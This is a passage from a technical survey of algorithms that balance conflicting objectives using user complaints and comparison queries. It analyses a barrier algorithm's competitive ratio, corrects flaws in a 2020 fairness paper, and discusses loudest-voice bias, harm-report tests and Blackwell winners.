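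Let the centre cost C to fix and each of n leaves cost 1. First come C complaints about the centre, then C about the first leaf, C about the second, and so on, each with a loss of 1. The optimum puts up with the complaints about the centre and fixes every leaf before its complaints begin, for a total of C + n. The barrier algorithm's loss has three parts:

- The centre costs 2C, half from complaints and half from the fix.
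- The first leaf costs C + 1, because its complaints have to wear down the whole barrier before the algorithm can fix it.
- Each of the other n − 1 leaves costs 2, one complaint and one fix, because no barrier is left.

The algorithm's total loss is 3C + 2n − 1. (The paper gives the same totals with k in place of n, but describes a graph with only k − 1 leaves.) With C = 100 and 50 leaves, the algorithm loses 399 and the optimum loses 150.

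If each leaf had to overcome a barrier of 100 by itself, each would cost 101 and the total would be 5,250, or 35 times the optimum. Once the leaves' combined losses reach the cost of fixing the centre, there is no longer a good reason to protect that fix, whichever leaf the complaints were about.

### The proof

The theorem in the 2020 paper gives a competitive ratio of at most 2B + 4 for any conflict graph, a bound that does not include the number of criteria. The proof divides the algorithm's loss into pieces and matches each piece to a loss of the optimum.

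The algorithm's total loss has three parts. Let F be the total cost of its fixes. The loss from each complaint then splits into the amount that lowers barriers and a remainder. Let W be the sum of all the amounts that lower barriers and R the sum of all remainders. Every fix raises a barrier by at most its own cost, and complaints cannot remove more than the fixes have put up, so W is at most F. This gives

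total loss = F + W + R ≤ 2F + R.

Each criterion has an account for the optimum's loss. The account of criterion i contains everything the optimum loses on i, in complaints and in fixes, plus its loss from complaints about i's neighbours, to the extent that those complaints lowered i's barrier in the algorithm. The optimum's loss from a complaint therefore counts at most twice, once for the complaint's own criterion and once spread over the neighbours whose barriers the complaint lowered. The accounts add up to at most twice the optimum's total loss.

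It remains to compare the two sides for each criterion i. The proof cuts the timeline at every moment when the algorithm fixes i. An interval between two fixes has a first part, in which i is fixed, and a second part, which begins when the algorithm fixes a neighbour and thereby unfixes i. The algorithm's share for this interval is 2c_i plus the remainders of the complaints about i. The paper bounds these remainders by B · c_i, for a total of (B + 2)c_i. It then shows that the account of i grows by at least c_i in the same interval, distinguishing three cases:

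- The optimum fixes i at some point in the interval. It then spends c_i on the fix.
- The optimum leaves i unfixed throughout. The tally of i must reach c_i before the algorithm fixes it again, and the optimum incurs all the losses that the tally counts.
- The optimum keeps i fixed throughout, so it loses nothing on i itself. But the algorithm could unfix i only after complaints about i's neighbours had worn down a barrier of c_i. The optimum has all these neighbours unfixed, because they conflict with i, so it loses at least c_i on those complaints.

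The algorithm uses barriers because of the third case. In the example with two criteria, the optimum keeps the high-loss criterion fixed forever. The simple ski-rental rule gives up the high-loss criterion after one complaint about the low-loss one, when the optimum has lost only 1. With a barrier, the algorithm gives it up only after the optimum has lost C.

The algorithm therefore loses at most (B + 2) times the sum of all accounts. That sum is at most twice the optimum, so the loss is at most 2(B + 2) = 2B + 4 times the optimum.

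### Small gaps in the proof

For the rule described in the three steps above, the argument is sound except for some details, and repairing them raises the ratio slightly.

The three cases leave out an optimum that has i fixed at the start of an interval, unfixes it partway and never fixes it again in that interval, but this case is easy to add. If the optimum still has i fixed when the algorithm unfixes it, the reasoning of the third case applies. Otherwise, the optimum has i unfixed throughout the second part of the interval and incurs every loss in the tally.

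The assignment of fixes to intervals also needs to change. The paper assigns each fix to the interval that follows it, but there may be no complaints after the last fix, in which case the optimum has no loss in that interval to compare with the fix. If each fix is instead assigned to the interval it ends, every fix has a matching loss of at least c_i. The last interval then contains only remainders, which the same cases cover.

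The paper's bound on the remainders is slightly too low. A complaint has a remainder only if it leaves no barrier among the neighbours of i. The algorithm therefore fixes i at the first such complaint for which the tally has already reached c_i or reaches it with that complaint. The remainders before that complaint total less than c_i, and the complaint adds at most B, so the correct bound is c_i + B. For example, if c_i = 1, B = 1 and two complaints of 0.9 arrive, the remainders total 1.8, but the paper's bound is 1. The paper's bound holds when B and c_i are both at least 2, but the theorem also covers smaller values.

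With c_i + B, the algorithm's share of an interval is at most 3c_i + B. This is at most (B + 3)c_i because c_i is at least 1, so the competitive ratio becomes 2B + 6. If all complaints cost exactly 1 and fixing costs are whole numbers, there is no overshoot and the ratio is 6, which the paper's formula also gives for B = 1.

### The fixing rule as printed

The pseudocode in the 2020 preprint differs from the rule above in its third step. It fixes criterion i when

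τ_i ≥ max(c_i, the sum of the remaining barriers of i's neighbours),

and it then sets the tallies of all the neighbours of i to 0, as well as that of i.

The condition compares the tally with the remaining barriers. Each complaint of 1 raises the tally by 1 and lowers a barrier by 1, so the two are equal once the barrier has fallen by half. In the star with C = 100, the algorithm fixes the first leaf after 50 complaints, not after the 100 that the paper's text describes. The centre is then unfixed but still has a barrier of 50, which the following leaves reduce. The second leaf needs 25 complaints, the third 13, and so on, until the barrier reaches 0 at the seventh leaf. The total for 50 leaves is 393, slightly less than 399.

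Fixing early does more harm when the same two criteria keep displacing each other. In the two-criterion example, the algorithm now gives up the expensive criterion every 50 rounds instead of every 100:

| Rule | Loss over 1,000 rounds with C = 100 | Ratio to the optimum of 1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ski-rental rules | 202,000 | 184 |
| Barriers, printed condition | 5,020 | 4.6 |
| Barriers, fixing only when none is left | 3,010 | 2.7 |

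These ratios are still below 6, but the printed condition breaks the third case of the proof, which requires the whole barrier of i to be worn down. Under that condition, a criterion can be unfixed even when its barrier is untouched. Suppose a criterion that costs 100 or less has two fixed neighbours, each with a barrier of 100. Its first 100 complaints may all go towards one of the barriers. The tally and the remaining barriers then both total 100, so the algorithm fixes the criterion and unfixes both neighbours. If an optimum kept the second neighbour fixed, that neighbour's account may be empty for this interval. The larger losses in the table do not show that the ratio is unbounded under the printed condition alone, but the proof no longer establishes a limit.

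Resetting the neighbours' tallies is a more serious mistake, and it makes the theorem false for the algorithm as printed. A counterexample is a star whose centre costs 100 and whose 100 leaves cost 1 each. Each round has 99 complaints about the centre, then one about a leaf that has had none before. Every complaint has a loss of 1.

After 99 complaints, the centre's tally is one short of its fixing cost. The leaf's complaint then meets no barrier, so the algorithm fixes the leaf at once and resets the centre's tally to 0. This repeats every round, so the algorithm never fixes the centre. Each round costs 99 + 1 + 1 = 101, so 100 rounds cost 10,100. The optimal solution is to fix the centre at the start for 100 and incur 1 for each of the 100 complaints about leaves, for a total of 200. The ratio is therefore 50.5, which exceeds the theorem's bound of 6 for B = 1.

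With n leaves and a centre that costs n, the same construction gives a loss of n(n + 1) against 2n, a ratio of (n + 1)/2. So the printed algorithm's ratio grows with the number of criteria and exceeds the theorem's limit when there are 12 or more leaves. The proof fails because its bound on the remainders assumes that the tally of an unfixed criterion keeps growing until the algorithm fixes it.

If the algorithm keeps the neighbours' tallies, it fixes the centre at the first complaint of the second round, and the loss over all 100 rounds is 301. With this correction and the condition that no barrier may be left, the algorithm is the one in the three steps above, and the ratio of 2B + 6 holds.

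Both mistakes are in the pseudocode of the 2020 preprint and do not invalidate the idea behind the algorithm. In the 2024 version, Awasthi and colleagues move the adversarial setting to an appendix and again announce algorithms with competitive-ratio guarantees.

### Why the number of states does not matter

For twenty criteria without conflicts, separate ski-rental rules achieve a ratio of 2, although the lower bound of 2n − 1 for metrical task systems with n states is over two million. A ratio that does not depend on the number of criteria therefore does not contradict that bound.

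The lower bound does not apply here because complaints are a very restricted kind of task. The bound needs an adversary that can impose a cost on the algorithm's current state alone, but a complaint about diversity costs the same in every state where diversity is unfixed, which is half of all states when there are twenty compatible criteria. The adversary can therefore raise the algorithm's cost only by also raising the cost of every rival schedule that has left diversity unfixed, and a schedule that has fixed diversity has incurred a cost of c_i to do so. The lower bound also assumes that moving between two states costs the same in both directions, whereas here unfixing a criterion is free.

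This protection holds only if there are no correlation sets. If the loss from a complaint could depend arbitrarily on all the other criteria, an adversary could again single out the current state.

The two models are nearly the same when there are only two criteria, which conflict and have the same fixing cost. Leaving both unfixed is never better than keeping one fixed, so the service effectively has two states, with the same cost to move in either direction. A complaint about the unfixed criterion adds a cost in the current state but not in the other. The lower bound of 2n − 1 then applies with n = 2, so no deterministic algorithm can guarantee a ratio below 3.

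The barrier algorithm's competitive ratio is worse than 3. If each fix costs C, and phases of C complaints about one criterion alternate with phases of C complaints about the other, the algorithm loses 2C in every phase. An optimum that keeps one criterion fixed loses C in every second phase, so the ratio is 4. When complaints are very small compared with fixing costs, the worst ratio of the corrected algorithm is therefore between 4 and 6.

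### Large complaints and steady complaints

B is the largest loss one criterion can suffer before the service can react, measured in units no larger than the work the easiest fix takes. If the easiest fix takes an hour of work and one scandal causes a loss equal to 500 hours, B is 500 and the guaranteed ratio is 1,006. The algorithm could then lose a thousand times as much as necessary and still meet the guarantee.

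Every deterministic algorithm has a competitive ratio that grows with B. Suppose two criteria conflict, fixing either one costs 1, and every step brings a complaint with loss B about whichever criterion the algorithm has left unfixed. The algorithm then loses at least B in every step. Someone who knows the sequence in advance can fix the right criterion before each complaint, at a cost of at most 1 per step, so the ratio is at least B.

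The formula 2B + 6 is often too pessimistic, though, because it combines the largest complaint with the cheapest fix even if they belong to different criteria. The proof gives a finer bound. If B_i is the largest loss from complaints about criterion i in one step, the ratio is at most

6 + 2 · (the largest value of B_i/c_i over all criteria).

A criterion whose scandals cause large losses does little to weaken this bound if it is also expensive to fix. Designers can lower every B_i by responding to complaints more often. A team that reviews them weekly may face seven times the loss per step of one that reviews them daily.

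Even when complaints are small, a service with a good competitive ratio may not settle on a good compromise. Suppose relevance and diversity conflict, each costs 100 to fix, and each draws steady complaints when unfixed, 1 a day for relevance and 0.5 for diversity. The best choice is to keep relevance fixed and accept complaints of 0.5 a day. The barrier algorithm keeps relevance fixed for 200 days, until complaints about diversity have cost 100, then keeps diversity fixed for 100 days, until complaints about relevance have cost 100, and repeats this forever. Each 300-day cycle costs 200 in complaints and 200 in fixes, or about 1.33 a day. This is 2.7 times the optimum, well within the guarantee, but only slightly better than the 1.5 a day of never fixing anything.

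The regret therefore grows by about 0.83 a day, so the average regret per day does not vanish. The algorithm discards a criterion's complaints each time it fixes that criterion, so its choices never reflect that relevance matters twice as much. An algorithm with vanishing regret would eventually stop changing back to diversity. Cortes and colleagues also use regret in 2026 for adversarial losses with continuous settings.

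## From fairness to general objectives, 2022 to 2025: what complaints can tell a system

The guarantees of both the stochastic and the adversarial algorithms are stated in complaint losses, so they are useful only to the extent that those losses reflect what users experience. The later versions of the model add both a more detailed account of where the losses come from and an experiment with data about real people.

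The 2020 paper was about fairness alone. In 2022, Awasthi and colleagues presented the model under its broader title at workshops of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. "Unfairness complaints" became "user feedback", and a criterion could now be anything designers measure. A 40-page peer-reviewed version followed from a symposium on AI and mathematics in January 2024. The journal version, due in 2026 in the *Annals of Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, has fairness in its title again (*Balancing Fairness*). Awasthi and colleagues still listed "ML fairness" as a keyword in 2022, and the new experiment is also about fairness.

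The motivation changed more than the mathematics. In 2020 the argument was that nobody agrees on a definition of fairness. By 2024 it was that a recommender has hundreds of metrics and no single one defines a good recommendation. Awasthi and colleagues also make explicit the assumption that the population the system serves stays the same and that complaints only reveal shortcomings that were there from the start. With COMPAS, complaints would lead the designers to train for equal false positive rates, although nothing about the defendants had changed.

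### From a complaint to a loss

Each complaint must first be assigned to the right criterion. Specialists can do this, or a classifier trained on past complaints can, with expert auditors checking and relabelling some of its results. The specialists or the classifier may also classify a complaint as irrelevant and leave it unassigned, which Awasthi and colleagues see as some protection against coordinated attacks.

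Wrong assignments do less damage than wrong rejections. The algorithms look for the state with the smallest total loss, and a relevance complaint wrongly assigned to diversity still counts towards the total of the state in which it arrived, although it distorts the estimates for other states by making diversity seem to depend on relevance. A rejected complaint is not counted at all. In the three-criterion recipe service, fixing diversity and revenue gives a daily loss of 6 and fixing relevance gives 7. If the classifier wrongly rejects a third of all complaints about diversity and revenue, these totals fall to about 5.3 and 5, and the service will choose to fix relevance.

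As in 2020, designers derive the conflict graph and the fixing costs from past repairs. A team with no records of repair costs can set every fixing cost to 1.

That default can cause problems, because costs matter only relative to complaint losses. In the stochastic setting, a wrong fixing cost does little lasting harm because the best state does not depend on it. But the barrier algorithm uses fixing costs to decide how many complaints justify a change, so if the true cost is 50 and the team enters 1, it will make changes far too often.

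### The experiment with census data

Awasthi and colleagues ran their applied test on the Adult dataset, which describes almost 49,000 people by 124 features. A classifier has to predict whether each person earns more than $50,000 a year. The five criteria are overall accuracy, the true positive rate (the share of high earners whom the classifier recognises) for white and for black people, and the AUC for each of these groups. They call these criteria equivalent to those in the COMPAS dispute, although ProPublica's main charge there was about false positives. They set the cost of every fix to 1, and each criterion forms its own correlation set.

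The loss for accuracy is the classifier's error rate. For the other criteria, the loss is the gap between the group and the whole population, minus a tolerance of 0.005. If the classifier recognises 60% of all high earners but 52% of black high earners, the loss for that criterion is 0.08 − 0.005 = 0.075.

To find the conflicts, the researchers trained a classifier under the constraints for each of the 32 combinations of criteria, using a TensorFlow toolkit for constrained optimisation. They then measured the losses on test data and counted a combination as invalid if the loss of any criterion exceeded 0.01. This threshold cannot apply to the accuracy criterion, because classifiers usually get well over a tenth of this dataset wrong and no combination would pass. In the instance they plot, four combinations were valid.

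A conflict graph with five criteria always has at least six valid states, because the state with nothing fixed and the five states with a single fixed criterion are always independent sets. Since the experiment had only four valid states, at least two of these six must have failed the test, so its structure differs from that of the model in the theorems. The optimistic algorithm is supposed to begin by visiting exactly these six states. The conflicts in the experiment also depend on the dataset and the tolerance, whereas in the model they are independent of the data, and any slack between criteria is left to future work.

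The simulation used 16,000 examples to update the classifier and the rest to generate complaints. In each step it calculated the losses on a random batch drawn from the rest. The benchmark was the single state with the lowest average loss over the whole sequence. After a short period of exploration, the optimistic algorithm's loss settled close to the benchmark's.

This confirms that engineers can build all the parts of the model for a real classifier. It provides little evidence about the algorithm's main advantage, which is to avoid trying every state, because with four states a team could try them all.

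The loss function also overstates unfairness when batches are small. Suppose a batch contains 25 black high earners and the classifier recognises each with probability 0.6, the same as for everyone else. The share it recognises in the batch will typically be about 10 percentage points too high or too low, and the loss counts both as unfairness. A perfectly equal classifier has an average loss of about 0.07, and one with a true gap of 8 points has about 0.10. Larger batches reduce the problem, but it is always worst for the smallest groups.

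The more serious limitation is that the experiment uses losses measured on a random sample of people instead of actual complaints, which would not come from a random sample.

### Loud users and coordinated users

Suppose 3,000 users of the recipe service are dissatisfied whenever it neglects relevance, and 1,000 whenever it neglects diversity. Each day, 1% of the first group complain if relevance is neglected, and 5% of the second complain if diversity is. The service then receives an average of 30 complaints a day if it neglects relevance and 50 if it neglects diversity, so a system that minimises complaints will satisfy diversity. More data will not correct this, since the averages converge to 30 and 50. The system can have vanishing regret and still settle permanently on the choice that leaves three times as many people dissatisfied.

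Awasthi and colleagues call this the loudest voice effect and warn against using the number of complaints as the loss. Their own losses avoid it because the gap between two true positive rates does not depend on how many people complained about it.

But to calculate that gap, the designers need the true outcomes for a representative sample that includes people who never complained. With that sample, they can calculate the loss without using complaints. Complaints can still reveal a gap that nobody had thought of measuring, but they no longer set the tradeoff. In many applications, no such sample exists. A bank does not find out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans, and the relevance of a recipe has no true value apart from what users think of it. In these cases, the designers have to estimate how often dissatisfied users complain, or ask a random selection of users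 directly.

The 2024 paper does not solve the problem of deliberate manipulation. It describes a malicious group that files many complaints to force a new criterion into the graph, but treats this as outside its scope. Such a group could also change the system's decisions without adding a criterion. In the recipe service, the best two states differ by 1 a day, so false complaints worth slightly more than that, filed whenever relevance is unfixed, would change the decision. Rejecting irrelevant complaints stops crude spam, but it would not stop these, because they would look like any other complaint about relevance. The adversarial version of the model does not help either, because its adversary controls when complaints arrive, but every complaint still counts as a real loss.

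Closing the list of criteria would keep such groups out, but the system could then miss real unfairness. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify that a model is fair. The proof represents the difference between two groups' data as a vector, and each criterion as another vector that can detect a difference in only one direction. A model that meets every criterion on the list can still treat the groups differently in other directions. The theorem allows approximate fairness, and it identifies the criteria that leave the least room for hidden differences. Still, a system with a fixed list will eventually receive justified complaints that fit none of its criteria, and its designers need a way to distinguish these from complaints produced by a campaign or by chance.

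### Testing whether reports add up

Chance, at least, is manageable. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, study databases to which people report bad experiences with a system, and ask when the reports are evidence that it harms some group more than others. Their test compares a group's share of the reports, μ_G, with its share of the people who use the system, μ_G⁰, which they assume is known. It raises an alarm if there is enough evidence that

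μ_G > β · μ_G⁰

for a chosen factor β.

A group may be over-represented in reports because it suffers more harm or because it reports harm more readily. Let ρ_G be the number of reports per harmful event in group G, and ρ the same ratio for everyone. If ρ_G is at most b times ρ, a group that exceeds the threshold suffers harm at least β/b times as often as the average. For example, if β = 1.75 and the group reports at most 25% more readily than average, it suffers harm at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times as often. Since b cannot be estimated from the data, someone has to assume a value.

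Reports arrive one at a time, and anyone who repeats an ordinary statistical test after each one will eventually get a false alarm. Dai and colleagues prevent this with several methods, one of which works like a series of bets. For a group with 10% of the users and β = 2, the threshold is 20% of the reports. A gambler starts with 1 and bets each time that the next report will come from the group. At the highest stake, a report from the group multiplies the gambler's money by 1.8 and any other report multiplies it by 0.8. If the group's true share of reports is 20%, the average factor is 0.2 · 1.8 + 0.8 · 0.8 = 1, so the game is fair. If the share is lower, the game is unfavourable. In either case, the chance of ever reaching 290 is at most 1/290.

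With 29 groups and one gambler for each, the chance that any of them ever reaches 290 without good reason is therefore at most 10%, however long the database runs. If a group's true share is 40%, its gambler's money grows by about 10% per report and reaches 290 after roughly 56 reports. The actual test takes a little longer because it starts with a stake of zero and adjusts it as reports come in.

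Checking many groups requires few extra reports, since the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Small groups are harder to protect. For a simpler test based on averages, Dai and colleagues prove a bound that grows with 1/(μ_G − βμ_G⁰)². If two groups are equally over-represented but one is a tenth the size of the other, the smaller group's bound is a hundred times as large.

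They tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. With β = 2, the betting test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later studies identified the same groups. However, the test started from reports that mentioned myocarditis, so somebody already had to suspect that side effect.

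The second case study is closer to a complaint-driven system. It uses 183,000 mortgage applications rejected by three large American lenders in 2019, and divides the applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. The harm is a rejection despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. Since no reports of this harm exist, Dai and colleagues simulated them under three assumptions about who complains. The table shows averages for the betting test over 100 random orders of the reports. Relative risk is how often members of the first group flagged actually suffered the harm, compared with the average applicant.

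| Who reports | Reports until alarm, β = 1.2 | Relative risk | Reports until alarm, β = 1.8 | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone who was rejected | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly people with weak finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

(In the first row with β = 1.8, one of the 100 runs raised no alarm within 40,000 reports.)

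Even when the people with the weakest case complained most, the test found a group that lenders had treated unusually badly, though the theory does not guarantee this. In the last row, some groups report up to 2.7 times as readily as average, so the bound β/b is only 1.8/2.7, or 0.67, which would allow the flagged group to be better off than most. The test worked because the groups in this dataset with many rejections overall also had many unjustified ones.

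Awasthi and colleagues' model could require a group to pass such a test before its complaints create a new criterion. This would stop designers from reacting to coincidences, but not to a campaign of false reports. If a group with 5% of the users files 100 of 2,000 reports, 112 false ones are enough to lift its share above 10%, and with some more the group will pass the test at β = 2. The test also cannot help people who do not report at all.

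### When silence is missing data

In the complaint model, a day without complaints about diversity counts as zero loss, whether users were satisfied or just didn't bother to react. In *Can Probabilistic Feedback Drive User Impacts in Online Platforms?*, Dai, Flanigan and colleagues (2024) treat silence as missing data instead. Each arm in their bandit model is a piece of content. Showing item i produces a reaction with a fixed probability f_i, and the platform learns the loss only if there is a reaction. The platform's goal is exactly the users' welfare, so any harm comes from how it learns.

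They examine three ways of adapting a standard bandit algorithm, which expects a reaction every time:

- Show each chosen item for a block of fixed length, long enough to make at least one reaction almost certain. The reaction rate then has practically no effect on how often users see an item.
- Show the item until somebody reacts. An item with a rate of 0.05 needs 20 showings per reaction on average, while one with a rate of 0.5 needs two, so users see more of the items that provoke few reactions.
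- Use blocks whose length is proportional to 1 + f_i. An item with a rate of 0.5 then gets blocks 43% longer than one with a rate of 0.05, so users see more of the items that provoke many reactions.

If losses are stochastic and the original algorithm has vanishing regret, all three versions also have vanishing regret. For an algorithm with regret of order √T, run for a million rounds with a lowest reaction rate of 0.05, the general bounds are about 29, 20 and 58 times the original bound. Waiting for a reaction has the best bound, but it can fill users' feeds with mediocre items. If an algorithm needs 100 reactions to discard an item, users see that item 200 times when the reaction rate is 0.5 and 2,000 times when it is 0.05.

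The third method has a different risk, because people may react more to incendiary posts, or to posts by people like themselves, without liking them more. Dai and colleagues cite an empirical study by Agan and colleagues (2023) in which standard learning algorithms over-represented content from users' own group.

The complaint model cannot be repaired in the same way, by ignoring silent days. That works only if the chance of a reaction does not depend on how dissatisfied people are, as in the bandit model, and satisfied users have nothing to complain about. As in the bandit model, though, low regret does not determine how a system treats its users while it learns. For example, a team that keeps every setting until it has collected 100 complaints will stay longest with the settings that draw the fewest complaints. This is sensible if users are content with those settings, but harmful if the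 people affected rarely complain.

### Is a tradeoff set by users more democratic?

In 2020 Awasthi and colleagues hoped that their model, because it takes reactions into account, was "more democratic or flexible" than a static definition of fairness, and therefore a better candidate for regulation. The main text of the 2024 version omits both this claim and the earlier concession that static definitions may suit regulators better. It warns about loud voices instead.

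It is accurate to call this approach "flexible", but "democratic" is an overstatement, because a count of complaints gives the most weight to those who complain most, while an election gives each person one vote. Designers can correct for this by measuring gaps in error rates, estimating reporting rates or rejecting suspicious complaints. Each correction makes the outcome more representative but moves the decision from the users back to the designers, who choose what to measure and reject.

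Awasthi and colleagues suggested in 2020 that a system which cannot meet all criteria at once might have a better chance of meeting them over time. But their stochastic algorithms are designed to settle in a single state, so in the recipe service the users who care about relevance lose permanently, by 6 to 7. The barrier algorithm does alternate between conflicting criteria, though only as a by-product of guarding against the worst case.

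The case for a static definition is strongest where a decision affects someone's liberty or income. But regulators can combine fixed rules with complaints. As Dai and colleagues point out, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 already contains provisions on individual reports of harm. A law can also require certain criteria and leave the rest to feedback. In the model, this means keeping the required criteria fixed, removing everything that conflicts with them, and running the same algorithms on what remains. The designers can then calculate how much the rule increases complaints. If the law required relevance in the recipe service, the lowest possible daily loss would rise from 6 to 7.

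## Asking users to compare: learning the weights of the objectives

A service can choose which users to ask and what to ask them, rather than rely only on complaints, which come mostly from people inclined to complain. The usual question is a comparison query, in which a user sees two options and says which is better. Users usually find this easier than giving numerical weights, but designers then have to infer a tradeoff from the answers.

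### Comparisons on each criterion

Suppose 60% of people prefer, overall, a driving policy that favours comfort to one that favours speed. The standard solution for such data is the von Neumann winner, a random mixture of options that has at least an even chance of beating any other option. One always exists if we assume that a mixture's chance of winning is the average of its parts' chances. A half-and-half mixture would then beat the comfortable policy with probability (0.5 + 0.4)/2 = 0.45, so the comfortable policy wins.

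Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, give an example in which a majority prefers the mixture to both pure policies. This can happen because each pure policy is bad at something, while the mixture is acceptable at everything. They therefore ask people to compare options on each criterion separately, and assume averaging only within a criterion. When a mixture π meets another mixture π′, the result is a score vector P(π, π′), which contains the probability that π wins on each criterion. Designers specify a target set S of acceptable score vectors. The Blackwell winner is the mixture π that minimises

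max over π′ of the distance from P(π, π′) to S.

The Blackwell winner is named after David Blackwell, who introduced target sets in 1956 for games with several payoffs. With a single criterion and a target of at least 1/2, it is the same as the von Neumann winner.

For example, suppose 80% of people find the comfortable policy more comfortable and 80% find the fast one faster. The target is a score of at least 0.4 on both criteria, and the distance to the target is the larger of the two shortfalls.

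| Candidate | Lowest comfort score | Lowest speed score | Distance to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable policy | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fast policy | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Half of each | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The mixture is the Blackwell winner, although it does not quite reach the target. No weighting of the criteria makes it the only winner. The comfortable policy wins when comfort has more than half the weight, the fast one wins when it has less, and everything ties at exactly half. Bhatia and colleagues prove that a suitable target set can reproduce any weighting, but that some Blackwell winners cannot be reproduced by any weighting.

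If S is convex, finding the winner is a convex optimisation problem, because the score vector changes linearly with π, the distance to a convex set is a convex function, and the maximum of convex functions is convex. Any locally best solution is therefore best overall. A standard method needs to check only the pure options as opponents, because a convex function on the set of mixtures is largest at a corner, and the corners are the pure options.

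The designers have to estimate the winning probabilities from users' answers. With d options and k criteria, about d²k/ε² answers, up to a logarithmic factor, are enough to keep the error in the distance to at most ε. Doubling the number of criteria doubles this number, and doubling the number of options quadruples it. Bhatia and colleagues also prove that for a target of at least 1/2 on every criterion, no method can improve on this by more than the logarithmic factor once the sample is large.

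The researchers tested the idea with five simulated driving policies, A to E, and five criteria: less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to collide. Fifty people compared all ten pairs of policies, so each estimated proportion is typically off by about 7 percentage points. Policy C won the overall comparison and also won under all nine weightings of the criteria they tried. They then calculated two Blackwell winners, R1 and R2, using two target sets they had fixed beforehand. R2 used policy E 65% of the time and C 31% of the time, while R1 used all five more evenly.

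A further 41 people compared these mixtures with the original policies. R2 beat C with 66% of the votes (p = 0.03), but 71% preferred C to R1. Since the hypothesis was that at least one of the two mixtures would beat C, a standard correction for two attempts doubles the p-value to about 0.06. The study is weak evidence that a Blackwell winner can improve on weights, and better evidence that the result depends on the target set. When the researchers asked people how important each criterion was, the average weights all fell between 0.18 and 0.22, which gave little guidance for choosing a target set.

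In this method, users' answers determine how the options perform on each criterion, but the designers choose the target set, which defines acceptable performance. Bhatia and colleagues leave open whether a system could choose this set automatically.

### Recovering one user's weights

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, infer the tradeoff itself from comparisons. They start from a known Markov decision process in which each step yields k rewards, one per objective. Each policy π therefore has a known value vector V^π, its expected total reward on each objective. The user has a hidden vector of weights w*, and the policy is worth

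w*_1·V^π_1 + … + w*_k·V^π_k

to that user. A query presents two policies. The user names the better one if they differ in worth by more than ε, and otherwise answers that they are indistinguishable.

Comparisons alone show which policy is better but not by how much. Shao and colleagues solve this with a "do nothing" policy, which has value zero on every objective. Using a policy with probability 0.6 and doing nothing otherwise is worth exactly 60% as much as the policy itself, so mixtures of this kind can serve as a measuring scale. The algorithm works as follows:

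1. For each objective, calculate the policy that maximises it. The user compares these policies, and the winner becomes the benchmark.
2. Without asking the user, choose further policies whose value vectors point in directions that the earlier ones do not cover.
3. For each of these, find the ratio of its worth to the benchmark's by binary search, using mixtures with "do nothing".
4. Solve the resulting linear equations for the weights and calculate the best policy for them.

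Suppose a user of the recipe service has hidden weights of 3 for relevance and 1 for diversity. The designers know the first two columns of numbers below, but not the last.

| Version | Relevance | Diversity | Worth to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused | 10 | 2 | 32 |
| Varied | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| Balanced | 9 | 6 | 33 |
| No recommendations | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The user prefers the focused version to the varied one, so the focused version is the benchmark and the ratio lies between 0 and 1. The service then asks whether the user would rather have the varied version every day or the focused one on half the days and nothing on the others. The mixture is worth 16, so the user chooses the varied version. With the focused version on three quarters of the days, the mixture is worth 24 and the user chooses it. At five eighths it is worth 20, and the user cannot distinguish the options. (The published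 search starts from a wider range and would need three more questions here.) The ratio of 0.625 gives the equation

0.625 · (10w_1 + 2w_2) = 4w_1 + 8w_2,

so w_1 = 3w_2. The service can now calculate that the balanced version is best, although the user has never seen it.

The estimated weights need not be exact. If the user cannot notice differences of up to 2, a search could stop at any ratio from 0.5625 to 0.6875, and the estimate of w_1/w_2 could be anywhere from 2.3 to 4.2. If the estimate is 4 or less, the service still chooses the balanced version. If it is above 4, the service chooses the focused version, which is worth 32 instead of 33.

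The number of queries is of order k · log(k/ε), which is called quasilinear because it grows only slightly faster than k. Finding the benchmark takes k − 1 comparisons. There are then at most k − 1 ratios to estimate, and each could initially be anywhere in a range proportional to k. Each answer halves the range, so doubling the number of objectives doubles the number of ratios to search for and adds one question to each search. If the benchmark is worth 16 times the smallest difference the user notices, as in the example, the procedure takes up to about 90 questions for ten objectives and 210 for twenty. For a recommender with 200 metrics it would take about 2,800, far more than most people would answer.

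Step 1 matters for accuracy because, if the benchmark were worth almost nothing to the user, differences too small for the user to notice would make every ratio inaccurate. The best policy cannot score higher on any objective than the specialist for that objective, so the specialists together are worth at least as much as the best policy. At least one specialist is therefore worth at least 1/k of the optimum. Even with imprecise answers, the benchmark is worth at least 1/(2k) of the optimum, provided ε is small enough. An improved version of the algorithm produces a policy that falls short of the optimum by at most the order of k^(13/6) · ε^(1/3). Because of the cube root, halving this bound requires a user who can notice differences one-eighth as large. Shao and colleagues do not know whether a better bound is possible.

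Users also need to understand what they are comparing, since a policy is a long list of states and actions. Shao and colleagues replace each policy with at most k + 1 weighted trajectories, which are examples of what could happen, whose weighted average equals the policy's value vector exactly. A random sample could leave out rare events such as crashes, which may be all that a safety-minded user cares about. To find the trajectories quickly, the algorithm extends them one step at a time and cuts their number back to k + 1 after each step.

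One of their examples compares a drive to the airport, which takes 40 minutes 90% of the time and three hours otherwise, with a subway ride that always takes one hour. The drive averages 54 minutes. Many travellers would still take the subway to be sure of catching their flight, but in the model, a user who cares only about travel time must choose the drive because it is faster on average. Real users' answers could therefore mislead the algorithm unless the designers include reliability as an objective.

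The model also assumes that users never make mistakes about differences larger than ε. If the user in the recipe example accidentally chose the mixture at one half, the search would continue below one half, where the options always differ by more than 4. It would never reach an indistinguishable pair, so as written it would never stop.

### Learning while the system runs

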